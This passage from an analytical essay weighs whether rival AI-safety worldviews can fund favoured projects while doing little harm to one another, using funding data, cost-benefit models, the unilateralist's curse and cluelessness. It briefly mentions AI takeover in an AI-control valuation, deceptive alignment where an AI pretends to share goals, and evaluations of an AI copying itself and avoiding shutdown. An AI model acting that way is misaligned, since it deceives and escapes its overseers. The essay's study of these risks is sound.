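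Some projects, by contrast, get no value from the first part of their money because they need an expensive laboratory before they can do anything. If emulation is like that, the pessimists can't make their request harmless by asking for a tenth of what they need.

There is some evidence on how fast returns fall. The 2026 post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* reports that this year both Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, lowered the standard a grant must meet. GiveWell's fell from eight times its benchmark to six, and Coefficient Giving's from 2,000 times its own benchmark to 1,000. A funder that halves its standard expects its weakest grants to do half as much good per dollar. But the gift was for global health, where evaluators can count the lives a programme saves, and nobody has comparable figures for AI safety.

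In that field, people have had to revise their guesses about when returns start to fall. In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in a cause such as AI risk, and that spending much more would bring strongly diminishing returns. Ten years later it is on track to spend over a billion.

### Bargains between the schools

Schools with separate budgets can also make deals. Rethink Priorities lists the kinds of bargain that people with different worldviews might strike.

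In a compromise, two schools pool their money on a project that is neither's favourite. Suppose each has *X* dollars, values its own favourite at *a* per dollar and the joint project at *b* per dollar, and sees no value in the other's favourite. Alone, a school gets *aX*. If they pool their money, it gets *2bX*. Pooling is better for a school if

2bX > aX, or b > a/2

so both must think the joint project at least half as good as their favourite. If value grows with the square root of money, the comparison is between *b*√(2X) and *a*√X, and the joint project has to be 71% as good. A school with three times as much money as its partner needs a project that is 75% as good, even without diminishing returns, while the poorer partner needs only 25%.

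If all five invented measures cost the same, none meets the basic condition for any two schools. The transparency law comes closest, with scores of only 10, 30 and 40. Rethink Priorities likewise expects few compromises between the main worldviews in effective altruism, because each strongly favours a group, such as animals or future people, that the others give less weight.

In a trade, each school gives up something that the other dislikes. Donors to gun rights and gun control, for example, could both give to Oxfam instead. An offset is a smaller concession, in which a school keeps its project but pays to make up for the harm the project does by the other's standards. The open defensive tools do 30 points of harm by the pessimists' standards, so the normal-technology school could offset that by paying for 30% of the emulation programme, if the programme's value is proportional to its funding.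 Schools have less reason to offer offsets when only one side's work harms the other's goals. Work on AI may be bad for animals, for example, but work on animal welfare hardly affects AI, so AI funders gain nothing directly by compensating animal advocates.

Wagers and loans move money between possible futures or between dates, and they suit disputes over AI particularly well. Suppose the pessimists think there is an 80% chance of AGI within five years and the gradualists think there is a 30% chance. The gradualists give the pessimists $10 million now, and the pessimists promise to return $20 million in five years if AGI hasn't arrived. The pessimists expect to repay $4 million on average and the gradualists expect to receive $14 million, so each side expects to gain. Both sides can also gain from a simple loan if one school's projects are urgent and the other's can wait.

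This partly answers Shah. The amount of money stays the same, but a dollar can be worth more to one school now and to another later, so both can gain by changing when each spends it. If the pessimists took a fifth of the grant money this year and returned it with interest, the gradualists would count only the harm from the delay, which could reduce their 22-point loss enough to fall within the tolerance.

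The debt is hard to collect. By the time a payment is due, the borrower may have lost its donors, or may see a new emergency that seems more important than keeping its promise. Rethink Priorities notes that a single funder with several internal budgets can enforce such deals, whereas separate donors mostly can't. The lender also risks losing some of its future share, because if the borrower does well with the money, the funder may become more confident in the borrower's worldview and shift funding away from the lender.

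### Money, people and computing power in 2026

Ngo argued in 2022, on more practical grounds, that doubling a school's share of the money wouldn't change much in alignment, because people didn't know how to use more funding. Funders now find far more to pay for. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

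Manifund's estimates for the funders it follows add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, more than three times the total for 2025. Some money appears twice because funders give to each other, and several of the figures are plans or guesses.

Much more money may come. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw their pledges and that the value depends on the share price. The donors also haven't promised the money to AI safety.

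Money has good uses now, but funders also have much more of it and struggle to spend it well. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint on doing more. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a member of its staff, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct over $30 million in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million. Without that grantmaker, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

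Scott Alexander questioned this in a reply, naming five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million and do some good with it. The grantmaker answered that some groups want money from other sources, some have to wait until staff can assess them, and some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Only the last reason limits what the money can achieve. If money is idle because staff are short, the pessimists could spend it without taking anything from the gradualists, as long as they didn't need the same grantmakers to assess their projects.

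Ngo had acknowledged in 2022 that moving people would matter much more than moving money. Shah gave examples. If someone introducing newcomers to alignment gave the pessimists' worldview twice the weight, twice as many of them would go on to study it, and other lines of research would get fewer people. The same applies to fellowship places. Shah's objection is stronger for people than for money, especially now that Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them.

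One school's spending can also draw researchers away from work another school values. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries to compete for talent. A pessimist project could do the same with its own budget and hire away a fifth of the researchers on the alignment grants. The gradualists would then lose work they value even though their own budget was unchanged. Separate budgets prevent this loss only if the project hires its staff from elsewhere.

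Computing power is scarcer still, because a chip that runs a safety experiment can't serve a customer or train a stronger model at the same time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If the company shifts computing power from customers to safety, customers get less service now. If it shifts computing power from capability research instead, better models arrive later, and customers also wait longer for the chips that the research will free when it finishes.

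The cheaper source depends on how many of those chips customers could eventually use. In the main version of Gan's model, capability research is cheaper if customers would end up with less than 63.5% of the computing power. Above that share, taking from customers is cheaper.

Gan measures both costs as lost service to customers. In one scenario, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, so they aren't forecasts. Someone who puts the risk near zero sees two lost months and hardly any benefit. A pessimist might prefer to take the computing power from capability research, because they want the resulting delay, even though customers would regret it.

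### A foundation's budget and a government's

A foundation has a limited sum to divide, so money for one school's project usually comes out of another's. A government can also decide how much to spend in total. If it pays for emulation with a new tax, the gradualists' grants can continue, and each school counts as the loss whatever taxpayers would otherwise have bought.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how large the total should be. In Jones's model, people can spend part of their income now to lower the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the decade. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

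s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is around 180 years of an average American's consumption. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its income. This counts only people alive today.

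The full model gives larger numbers. Jones assumes a 1% risk over the decade. He also assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between zero and 2%. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was optimal in 65% of the runs.

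In a third of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. With Jones's other main assumptions unchanged, spending stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to roughly 0.3%. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology may well believe that one of these conditions holds, and would then regard 1% of GDP spent on AI risk as lost. That loss would be hard to call little harm, since for the United States it is about $280 billion a year, some 150 times what Manifund expects AI safety funders worldwide to give in 2026.

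Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similarly large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even with the low risk estimates they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But their comparison assumes that the money removes the danger completely, which no programme that anyone could fund today would do. Jones's figures also depend on a guess about effectiveness, and a field that can't find enough grantmakers for $1 billion probably couldn't use $280 billion well.

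For Ngo's rule, the more useful case is a cheaper one. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation has four steps:

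1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

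The benefit exceeds the cost even on these cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost. But they offer the 0.1-point figure as a plausible judgement and don't have the space to defend it for each measure.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total. At the same value per unit of risk, that spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. A sceptic who accepts that it would do at least this much has no reason to call it harmful. A sceptic who thinks it would achieve nothing would put the loss at about $3 per American per year.

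Shulman and Thornley would also use cost-benefit analysis to limit what people with one worldview can demand of everyone else. Their example is strong longtermism, the view that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. A government that acted on this view could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, such as cuts to pensions and medical care, for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would never accept such a policy, and that longtermists should instead campaign for the measures that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. They think governments should also fund projects that mainly benefit future people, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, but only as far as citizens are willing to pay. This resembles Ngo's rule, since people with an unusual worldview get some of what they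 want as long as it costs everyone else little.

Foundations may still be better placed to fund long-shot projects that only a minority supports. Interviewed in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger argued that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical case but would never win a majority vote. A foundation can fund emulation without voters agreeing that it is worth trying, but the pessimists' project then competes directly with everyone else's for the same money.

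### When an expensive action does little harm

A costly action can do little harm if the school that wants it pays from its own share, if the money would otherwise have gone unspent, or if the cost is tiny compared with the budget it comes from. Suppose the emulation programme costs $1 billion. If Congress funds it with new money and the programme hires neuroscientists who had no plans to work on alignment, the gradualists' loss stays close to 2 points. If Coefficient Giving funds it from this year's budget, the programme takes nearly all the money the organisation planned to spend on AI safety, and the gradualists lose most of what they value.

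The premise is therefore fairly secure for money, at least while funders have more than they can spend well. It is weaker for researchers and computing power, where a funder has to find out who would otherwise have used them. Shah also mentioned political influence, which is even harder to share. Shah would use it to get AI companies to adopt particular alignment methods, and expected Yudkowsky to use it quite differently. If legislators have time for only one AI bill this year, a school that persuades them to take up its bill delays everyone else's, even if the bill costs little.

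## Whether harm to other goals can be judged in advance

The fourth premise is that people can judge an action's harm accurately enough before it starts, when they can only guess at its side effects. The gradualists expect to lose 2 points from the emulation programme, but if they would actually lose 6, the programme fails the rule's test.

### Who makes the estimate

Supporters of an action have a motive to understate its harm, and a rival school with a veto has a motive to overstate it. Suppose supporters tend to halve the true figure and rivals tend to double it. If the limit is 5 points of harm, supporters would pass any action that does up to 10, while rivals would block any that does more than 2.5. Whether an action between those figures goes ahead would then depend on who judges its harm.

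The school that would suffer the harm is the natural judge of it, because the rule defines harm by that school's standards. But while the gradualists can say how bad it would be for them if ten alignment researchers left for the emulation programme, they have no special knowledge of how many would leave. A funder could ask the gradualists how much each departure matters and independent forecasters how many to expect. The gradualists could still exaggerate how much they care, but the funder can compare their answer with the losses they accept from their own projects. If their grants already move ten researchers a year from one topic to another without objection, losing ten to the emulation programme can hardly be a disaster for them.

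John Wentworth pointed out to richard_ngo that worldviews imply little outside their main concerns, so a rival school sometimes has no considered view of a programme's harms. The normal-technology school has a detailed account of how businesses take up new tools, but that account implies almost nothing about brain emulation. If its members report no harm, they may have looked for harm and found none, or they may never have thought about it. The funder needs to know which, because only the reports of members who looked are evidence that the programme is safe.

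### Harm to reputation

Some of the most important harms are indirect. In the thread about Yudkowsky, Shah reported hearing several machine-learning researchers dismiss AI risk as a crazy idea of Yudkowsky's. Gradualists depend on those researchers to adopt safer methods, so this was a loss by their standards, and it came from essays that cost almost nothing. But Shah couldn't say how many researchers had reacted this way, or how many would have ignored the subject anyway.

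Harm to other goals is hard to predict because it depends on how outsiders react, and outsiders often don't distinguish between the schools. If a pessimist project looks ridiculous, people may think less of everyone who works on AI safety. Even a project that rival schools consider harmless in itself, such as paying prominent people to engage with the arguments, could have this effect.

A funder can at least survey outsiders, for example by describing a proposed project to a random half of a group of machine-learning researchers and then asking the whole group how seriously they take AI risk. Political scientists have run similar experiments on the general public to test one of the most common complaints about the pessimists.

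### An experiment on distraction

Many researchers who work on AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, think warnings about extinction draw attention away from their work. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. If the editorial is right, every public warning the pessimists give does some harm by these researchers' standards.

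Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part only once. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the United States.

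Three treatment groups read about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with their opening lines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as the *New York Times* might write them, to keep the style constant. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every study used all three questions.

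The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The p-value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
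| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and nine of the ten effects are increases. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the third. Hoes and Gilardi's figures for the third study give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to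 do so.

These experiments are a rare test of whether one school's favoured action damages another school's goal, and they found little or no damage. But participants read five headlines once and answered straight afterwards, whereas a real campaign lasts for years. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. The experiments also measured the opinions of ordinary people, while much of the complaint is about ministers and funders, who have time for only so many meetings and money for only so many projects.

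The harm may also have been small because the warnings had little effect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, the campaign does little harm to researchers who study present harms, but it also gives the pessimists little chance of success, even if it is their best option.

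### Many small harms

If a government adopts twenty actions that each set the gradualists back 3 points, the gradualists lose 60 points in all, so the test has to apply to the actions together.

The government also has to keep the baseline fixed. If it measures each action against the world its previous actions left, it will record a loss of 3 points twenty times and never notice that the losses total 60. Supporters could exploit this by dividing a programme that does 12 points of harm into four parts that do 3 each.

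Errors also accumulate across actions. If each estimate is typically off by 2 points and the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total for twenty actions is typically off by 2 × √20, or about 9 points. But the errors often have a common cause. If the assessors overlook damage to the field's reputation and so understate the harm from every action by 2 points, the total is 40 points too low, and a portfolio that seems to do 20 points of harm to a school's goals would really do 60.

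### When several funders decide separately

Suppose an action would do serious harm by the gradualists' standards, and five funders could each pay for it. Each assesses the harm independently and has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is small, in which case they fund the action. The chance that all five get it right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one funds the action is about 67%.

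Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, *N* people each estimate a project's true value V*, but each estimate includes a random error. Anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. If the project is in fact harmful, the chance that a given person misjudges it is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

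where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, and the chance that somebody goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the action's true value is −1, the chance *p* that any one person judges it worthwhile and acts is about 16%. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. This happens even though they all want what is best for everyone and none of them is biased, because the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for the whole group.

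One of their historical examples is relevant to Ngo's rule. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

A single funder who searches through many actions faces a similar problem. Suppose the pessimists consider twenty actions, each of which would do 8 points of harm to the gradualists' goals, and their estimates of that harm have a standard deviation of 3 points. Each action has a 16% chance of appearing to do 5 points of harm or less, so the chance that at least one of the twenty seems acceptable is 97%. This weakens the many-options argument, because searching through more actions raises the chance of finding a harmless one but also the chance of finding one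 whose harm the pessimists have underestimated.

A foundation that applies Ngo's rule using only its own estimates will tend to approve too many actions, while a committee on which every school has a veto will tend to make the opposite error. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when any member of a group can stop a project, as the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can stop a resolution. If an action is harmless but each of five rival schools has an independent 20% chance of wrongly seeing serious harm in it, at least one will block it 67% of the time.

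Bostrom and colleagues suggest that funders share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, and that a funder who can't consult the others demand a larger margin of safety. In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally common, two people should each act only if their estimate of a project's value exceeds 0.54, and four people only if it exceeds 1. Similarly, a funder who would tolerate a harm of 5 should want an estimated harm well below 5 if others could fund the same action.

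The funders can also vote. If five assessors each have a 20% chance of error and follow the majority, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about 6%, whether the action is harmful or harmless. The chance falls this far only if their errors are independent. If they all rely on the same report, they will all be wrong 20% of the time. Voting also takes time, but a group can agree to wait. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

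The main objection to such deference is that progress often depends on people who ignore the majority. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that people may remember such dissidents' successes better than their failures, and that the vote could include outsiders whom the decision would affect.

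The objection matters a great deal for Ngo's rule, which is meant to support projects that most people think won't work. The schools would reject the emulation programme if they voted on whether to fund it, so they should vote only on how much harm it would do. A gradualist can think the programme hopeless and still rate its harm to the gradualists at 2 points.

### Effects nobody can foresee

Everything so far assumes that an action's harm has a true value, which people estimate with some error. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that for the largest questions nobody can even form a reasonable estimate. The argument is about impartial altruism, the aim of doing what is best for everyone, however far away or far in the future they are. It has three premises:

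1. To prefer one action to another on these grounds, people must have reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If their picture of the consequences is vague enough, they have no reason to expect this of either action.
3. When the consequences extend over the whole future, everyone's picture is that vague.

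DiGiovanni calls the source of the problem unawareness. Some possible outcomes have never occurred to anyone, and people can imagine others only in outline. While someone betting on a die knows all six possible outcomes, someone asking how a research programme will affect the next million years can't list all the possible outcomes.

One of DiGiovanni's worked examples concerns AI control, research on keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned. Suppose this research lowers the chance of a permanent AI takeover by 2 percentage points and raises the chance that well-meaning humans shape the long-run future by 1 point. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to outcomes worth zero. If a future under AI is worth 0.7 and a future under well-meaning humans is worth 2, the research has a net value of +0.006. If the human future is worth only 0.2, the net value is −0.012, so the research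 does harm. DiGiovanni considers both values for the human future defensible and any choice between them arbitrary.

For this reason DiGiovanni gives each action a set of expected values, one for each reasonable way of filling in the details. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every one of those ways. Otherwise people should suspend judgement about which is better for the world as a whole.

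Suppose that including long-run effects widens the gradualists' estimate for the emulation programme from −2 to a range of −40 to +60. The programme then fails if it has to stay within the tolerance on every reasonable estimate. Requiring only one favourable estimate would let it pass, along with almost anything else, including strict licensing.

Rejecting the programme isn't safe either, because going without it also has unforeseeable effects. If the government were already running the programme, cancelling it could have an effect anywhere from −60 to +40, so cancellation would fail the strict test too. Whatever was already happening would then continue only because it came first. Ngo's rule measures harm against the baseline as if the baseline were neutral, but DiGiovanni's argument removes the reason for trusting the baseline more than the action.

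Some critics of the argument say that the unknown good and bad effects should cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that when we discover a new effect, we learn something about the ones still undiscovered, and that it would be a strange coincidence if they balanced exactly. Ngo objects, in DiGiovanni's summary, that people face the same kind of ignorance in ordinary decisions, where nobody thinks they are clueless. DiGiovanni answers that the ignorance differs in degree, because in ordinary decisions people understand the mechanisms and have often succeeded before, so their conclusions don't depend on arbitrary guesses.

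In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument and received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The three judges, including DiGiovanni, had not significantly changed their minds by the end. First prize went to Elliott Thornley for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which accepts the sets of expected values but argues that people can still rule out some actions.

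Suppose someone has no idea how likely a claim is and can choose $40 for certain, a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, or a bet that pays $100 if it is false. Neither bet is better than the $40 on every estimate of the claim's probability. But tossing a coin to choose between the bets has an expected value of $50 however likely the claim is. The $40 is never the best choice, so Thornley would rule it out and choose something that is uniquely best on at least one reasonable estimate.

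Many best-shot actions would presumably qualify, since a school prefers them on its own estimates. But one judge objected in *Results* that an action can be the best on one estimate and terrible on another. For example, the estimates that favour staying at a relatively responsible AI company may differ completely from those that favour leaving to campaign for a pause. The harm test in Ngo's rule is meant to exclude such actions, but it depends on the comparisons that DiGiovanni says people can't make.

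*A case for ignoring unawareness* gives the more practical reply that people may as well assume the argument is wrong, because if it is right they have no good reason to choose one action over another. DiGiovanni points out that they would still have other reasons, such as honesty and compassion. Fairness could be another. Open Philanthropy's case for diversifying rests partly on what people with different values would agree to in advance, and such an agreement could include a promise not to cause one another foreseeable harm.

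The most useful response for a government or funder is to limit the test to harms that people can estimate. The gradualists could count the researchers and grants they would lose over the next ten years, and the normal-technology school could count delayed products and lost jobs. DiGiovanni thinks any line between the effects we can weigh and the rest is arbitrary. That is a serious problem for someone who wants to do what is best for the whole future, but less so for a government, because its main duty is to its citizens and Shulman and Thornley's calculation already counts only people alive today. A school could no longer block an action with objections about the distant future, but the limit would barely weaken the pessimists' case, since they expect the catastrophe to kill people alive today.

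### Safeguards

If harm means foreseeable harm, a funder can do a good deal to make estimates of it more reliable. The rival school should choose some of the assessors, and the assessors should put their estimates in writing, with a figure and an observable sign of the harm. The gradualists might predict, for instance, that the programme will hire five alignment researchers in its first year. The funder can check this later and give less weight to assessors who repeatedly predict harm that doesn't occur. It should also give less weight to supporters who repeatedly underestimate harm. The funder should use several assessors from each school and take the middle estimate, so that one person's mistake can't determine whether a project is approved.

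Another safeguard is to proceed in stages that people can reverse. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the emulation programme would cost the gradualists 2 points and a 20% chance that it would cost them 30. The expected loss is 7.6 points, so the programme fails. But a pilot a tenth of the size has an expected loss of only 0.76. If the pilot reveals which figure is right, the funder can stop after losing 3 points in the bad case and continue in the good one. The expected loss for the whole plan is then

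0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2

which is within the tolerance.

Running a pilot first works only if the harm appears early and stops when the project does. Nobody could recall the rabbits Thomas Austin released in Australia, and a laboratory can't withdraw a dangerous result after publishing it. A pilot may also be too small to provoke the reaction that a full programme would. If an action could do lasting harm that a pilot wouldn't reveal, the funder should require a much lower estimate of harm before starting.

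The last safeguard is a cap on the total harm to each school, measured from a baseline that stays fixed for a set period. With a cap of 15 points over five years, only five of the twenty actions that harm the gradualists by 3 points each could go ahead. The funder could choose the five that do the most good by their supporters' standards. But if the pessimists support some of the actions and the normal-technology school supports others, the funder can't compare them without a common unit. It could avoid the comparison by giving each of those two schools half of the cap, 7.5 points, which is enough for two actions each.

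## Two early examples: paid engagement with the arguments and brain emulation

In 2022 Ngo endorsed both of Shah's examples: paying people millions of dollars to spend a week engaging with the arguments, and achieving brain emulation before AGI. Funders have since tried something close to paid engagement, and neuroscientists have learned a lot about how hard emulation would be.

### Paying for attention

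Pessimists believe that their arguments are sound and that many of the people who decide how AI develops have never examined them closely. If they are right, getting the head of an AI company to think seriously about the arguments for a week might do more good than years of alignment research that pessimists expect to fail. Paying twenty such people $2 million each to do this would cost $40 million, about 2% of what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026.

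In the nearest real attempts, funders instead paid outsiders to change the funders' own minds. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probability estimates about AI and offered prizes for essays that changed those estimates by enough.

| Claim | Fund's credence | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
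| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or something comparably bad | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of these questions, or a new standard critique of its position, whether or not the work changed its credences. Entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake, so the fund arranged for a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction) to review some entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000.

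FTX filed for bankruptcy that November and the fund's staff resigned. Nick Beckstead, who had helped run the competition, wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. The competition had still attracted serious essays. Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* lists Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" and a sceptical piece by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman among them.

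Open Philanthropy (2023) took up the idea, offering $225,000 in six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. It kept the judges anonymous so that entrants could not tailor essays to one judge's beliefs, but it disclosed the range of their views. The probabilities they gave for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, and those for existential catastrophe, assuming AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5% to 50%. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on whether it clarified the concepts.

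The contest drew 135 entries (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). At least four of the six winners argued against something pessimists tend to believe. One inferred from financial markets that investors didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years, and another put the default chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals, below 1%. Schukraft gave no figure for how far any judge's credences moved, and said that a different panel could reasonably have picked other winners. So the contest found arguments the judges valued, but it provides little evidence that payment changes minds.

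Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute measured participants' beliefs before and after debate. In the first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and subject experts argued in teams for months, but their views hardly converged. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Open Philanthropy gave the institute a $75,000 prize for the tournament because it considered the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

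The second study was an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI worked together to find out what would settle their dispute. According to the institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the worried group ended with a median estimate of a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics with 0.12%, and neither had moved much toward the other. The two groups also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

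These results should lower the pessimists' hopes for a week of paid reading. But the pessimists might not need many converts, because persuading one head of an AI company could matter a great deal. If each of the twenty people had a 5% chance of changing their mind, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### Whether the payment looks like a bribe

If someone accepts $2 million from pessimists and then calls for a halt, many people will assume that the pessimists bought the opinion. That person would lose much of their influence, and the scandal could discredit gradualists who had no part in the payment. The Future Fund had a related problem, since its largest prizes went only to people who disagreed with it. Beckstead thought this was hard to avoid because the fund was looking for information that would change its decisions. He pointed out, however, that people who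 shared its views could still win the $200,000 reference prize.

Shah's version can avoid rewarding any particular conclusion if the funder pays a fixed fee in advance, publishes the terms, and has a critic such as Narayanan present the other side during the same week. The offer should exclude ministers and officials, because even an unconditional payment to them could be illegal. Company executives may need their board's permission, and many are too rich for $2 million to matter, so the offer would probably work better on academics and senior engineers.

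The other schools could also object that the plan might succeed. Suppose the plan raises the chance of strict licensing, one of the five invented measures, by 5 percentage points. The normal-technology school scores licensing at −60, so it expects to lose 3 points. The gradualists score it at −20, so they expect to lose 1. Both losses are within the tolerance of 5. If the chance rose by 10 percentage points, the normal-technology school would expect to lose 6 points and could block the plan.

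A decision-maker has good reason to disregard this last objection. If a school could veto a discussion because it might persuade people, the school could protect its own errors indefinitely. The normal-technology school should also expect a fair hearing of both sides to win some people over to its view. The main remaining harm is to reputation, and a fixed fee and published terms would reduce that harm. Paid engagement then satisfies Ngo's rule, provided the pessimists still rank it near the top after seeing how little debate has moved people.

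### How brain emulation would work

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, whereas an emulation produces them through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one.

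Building one takes three kinds of work:

1. Researchers record neurons in living brains to learn how the cells respond to signals.
2. They preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice finely enough to show synapses, the connections between neurons. Software traces every neuron through the images to produce a connectome, a complete wiring diagram.
3. They write equations for the neurons and synapses, set the parameters from the recordings and the wiring, and run the equations on a computer connected to a simulated or robotic body.

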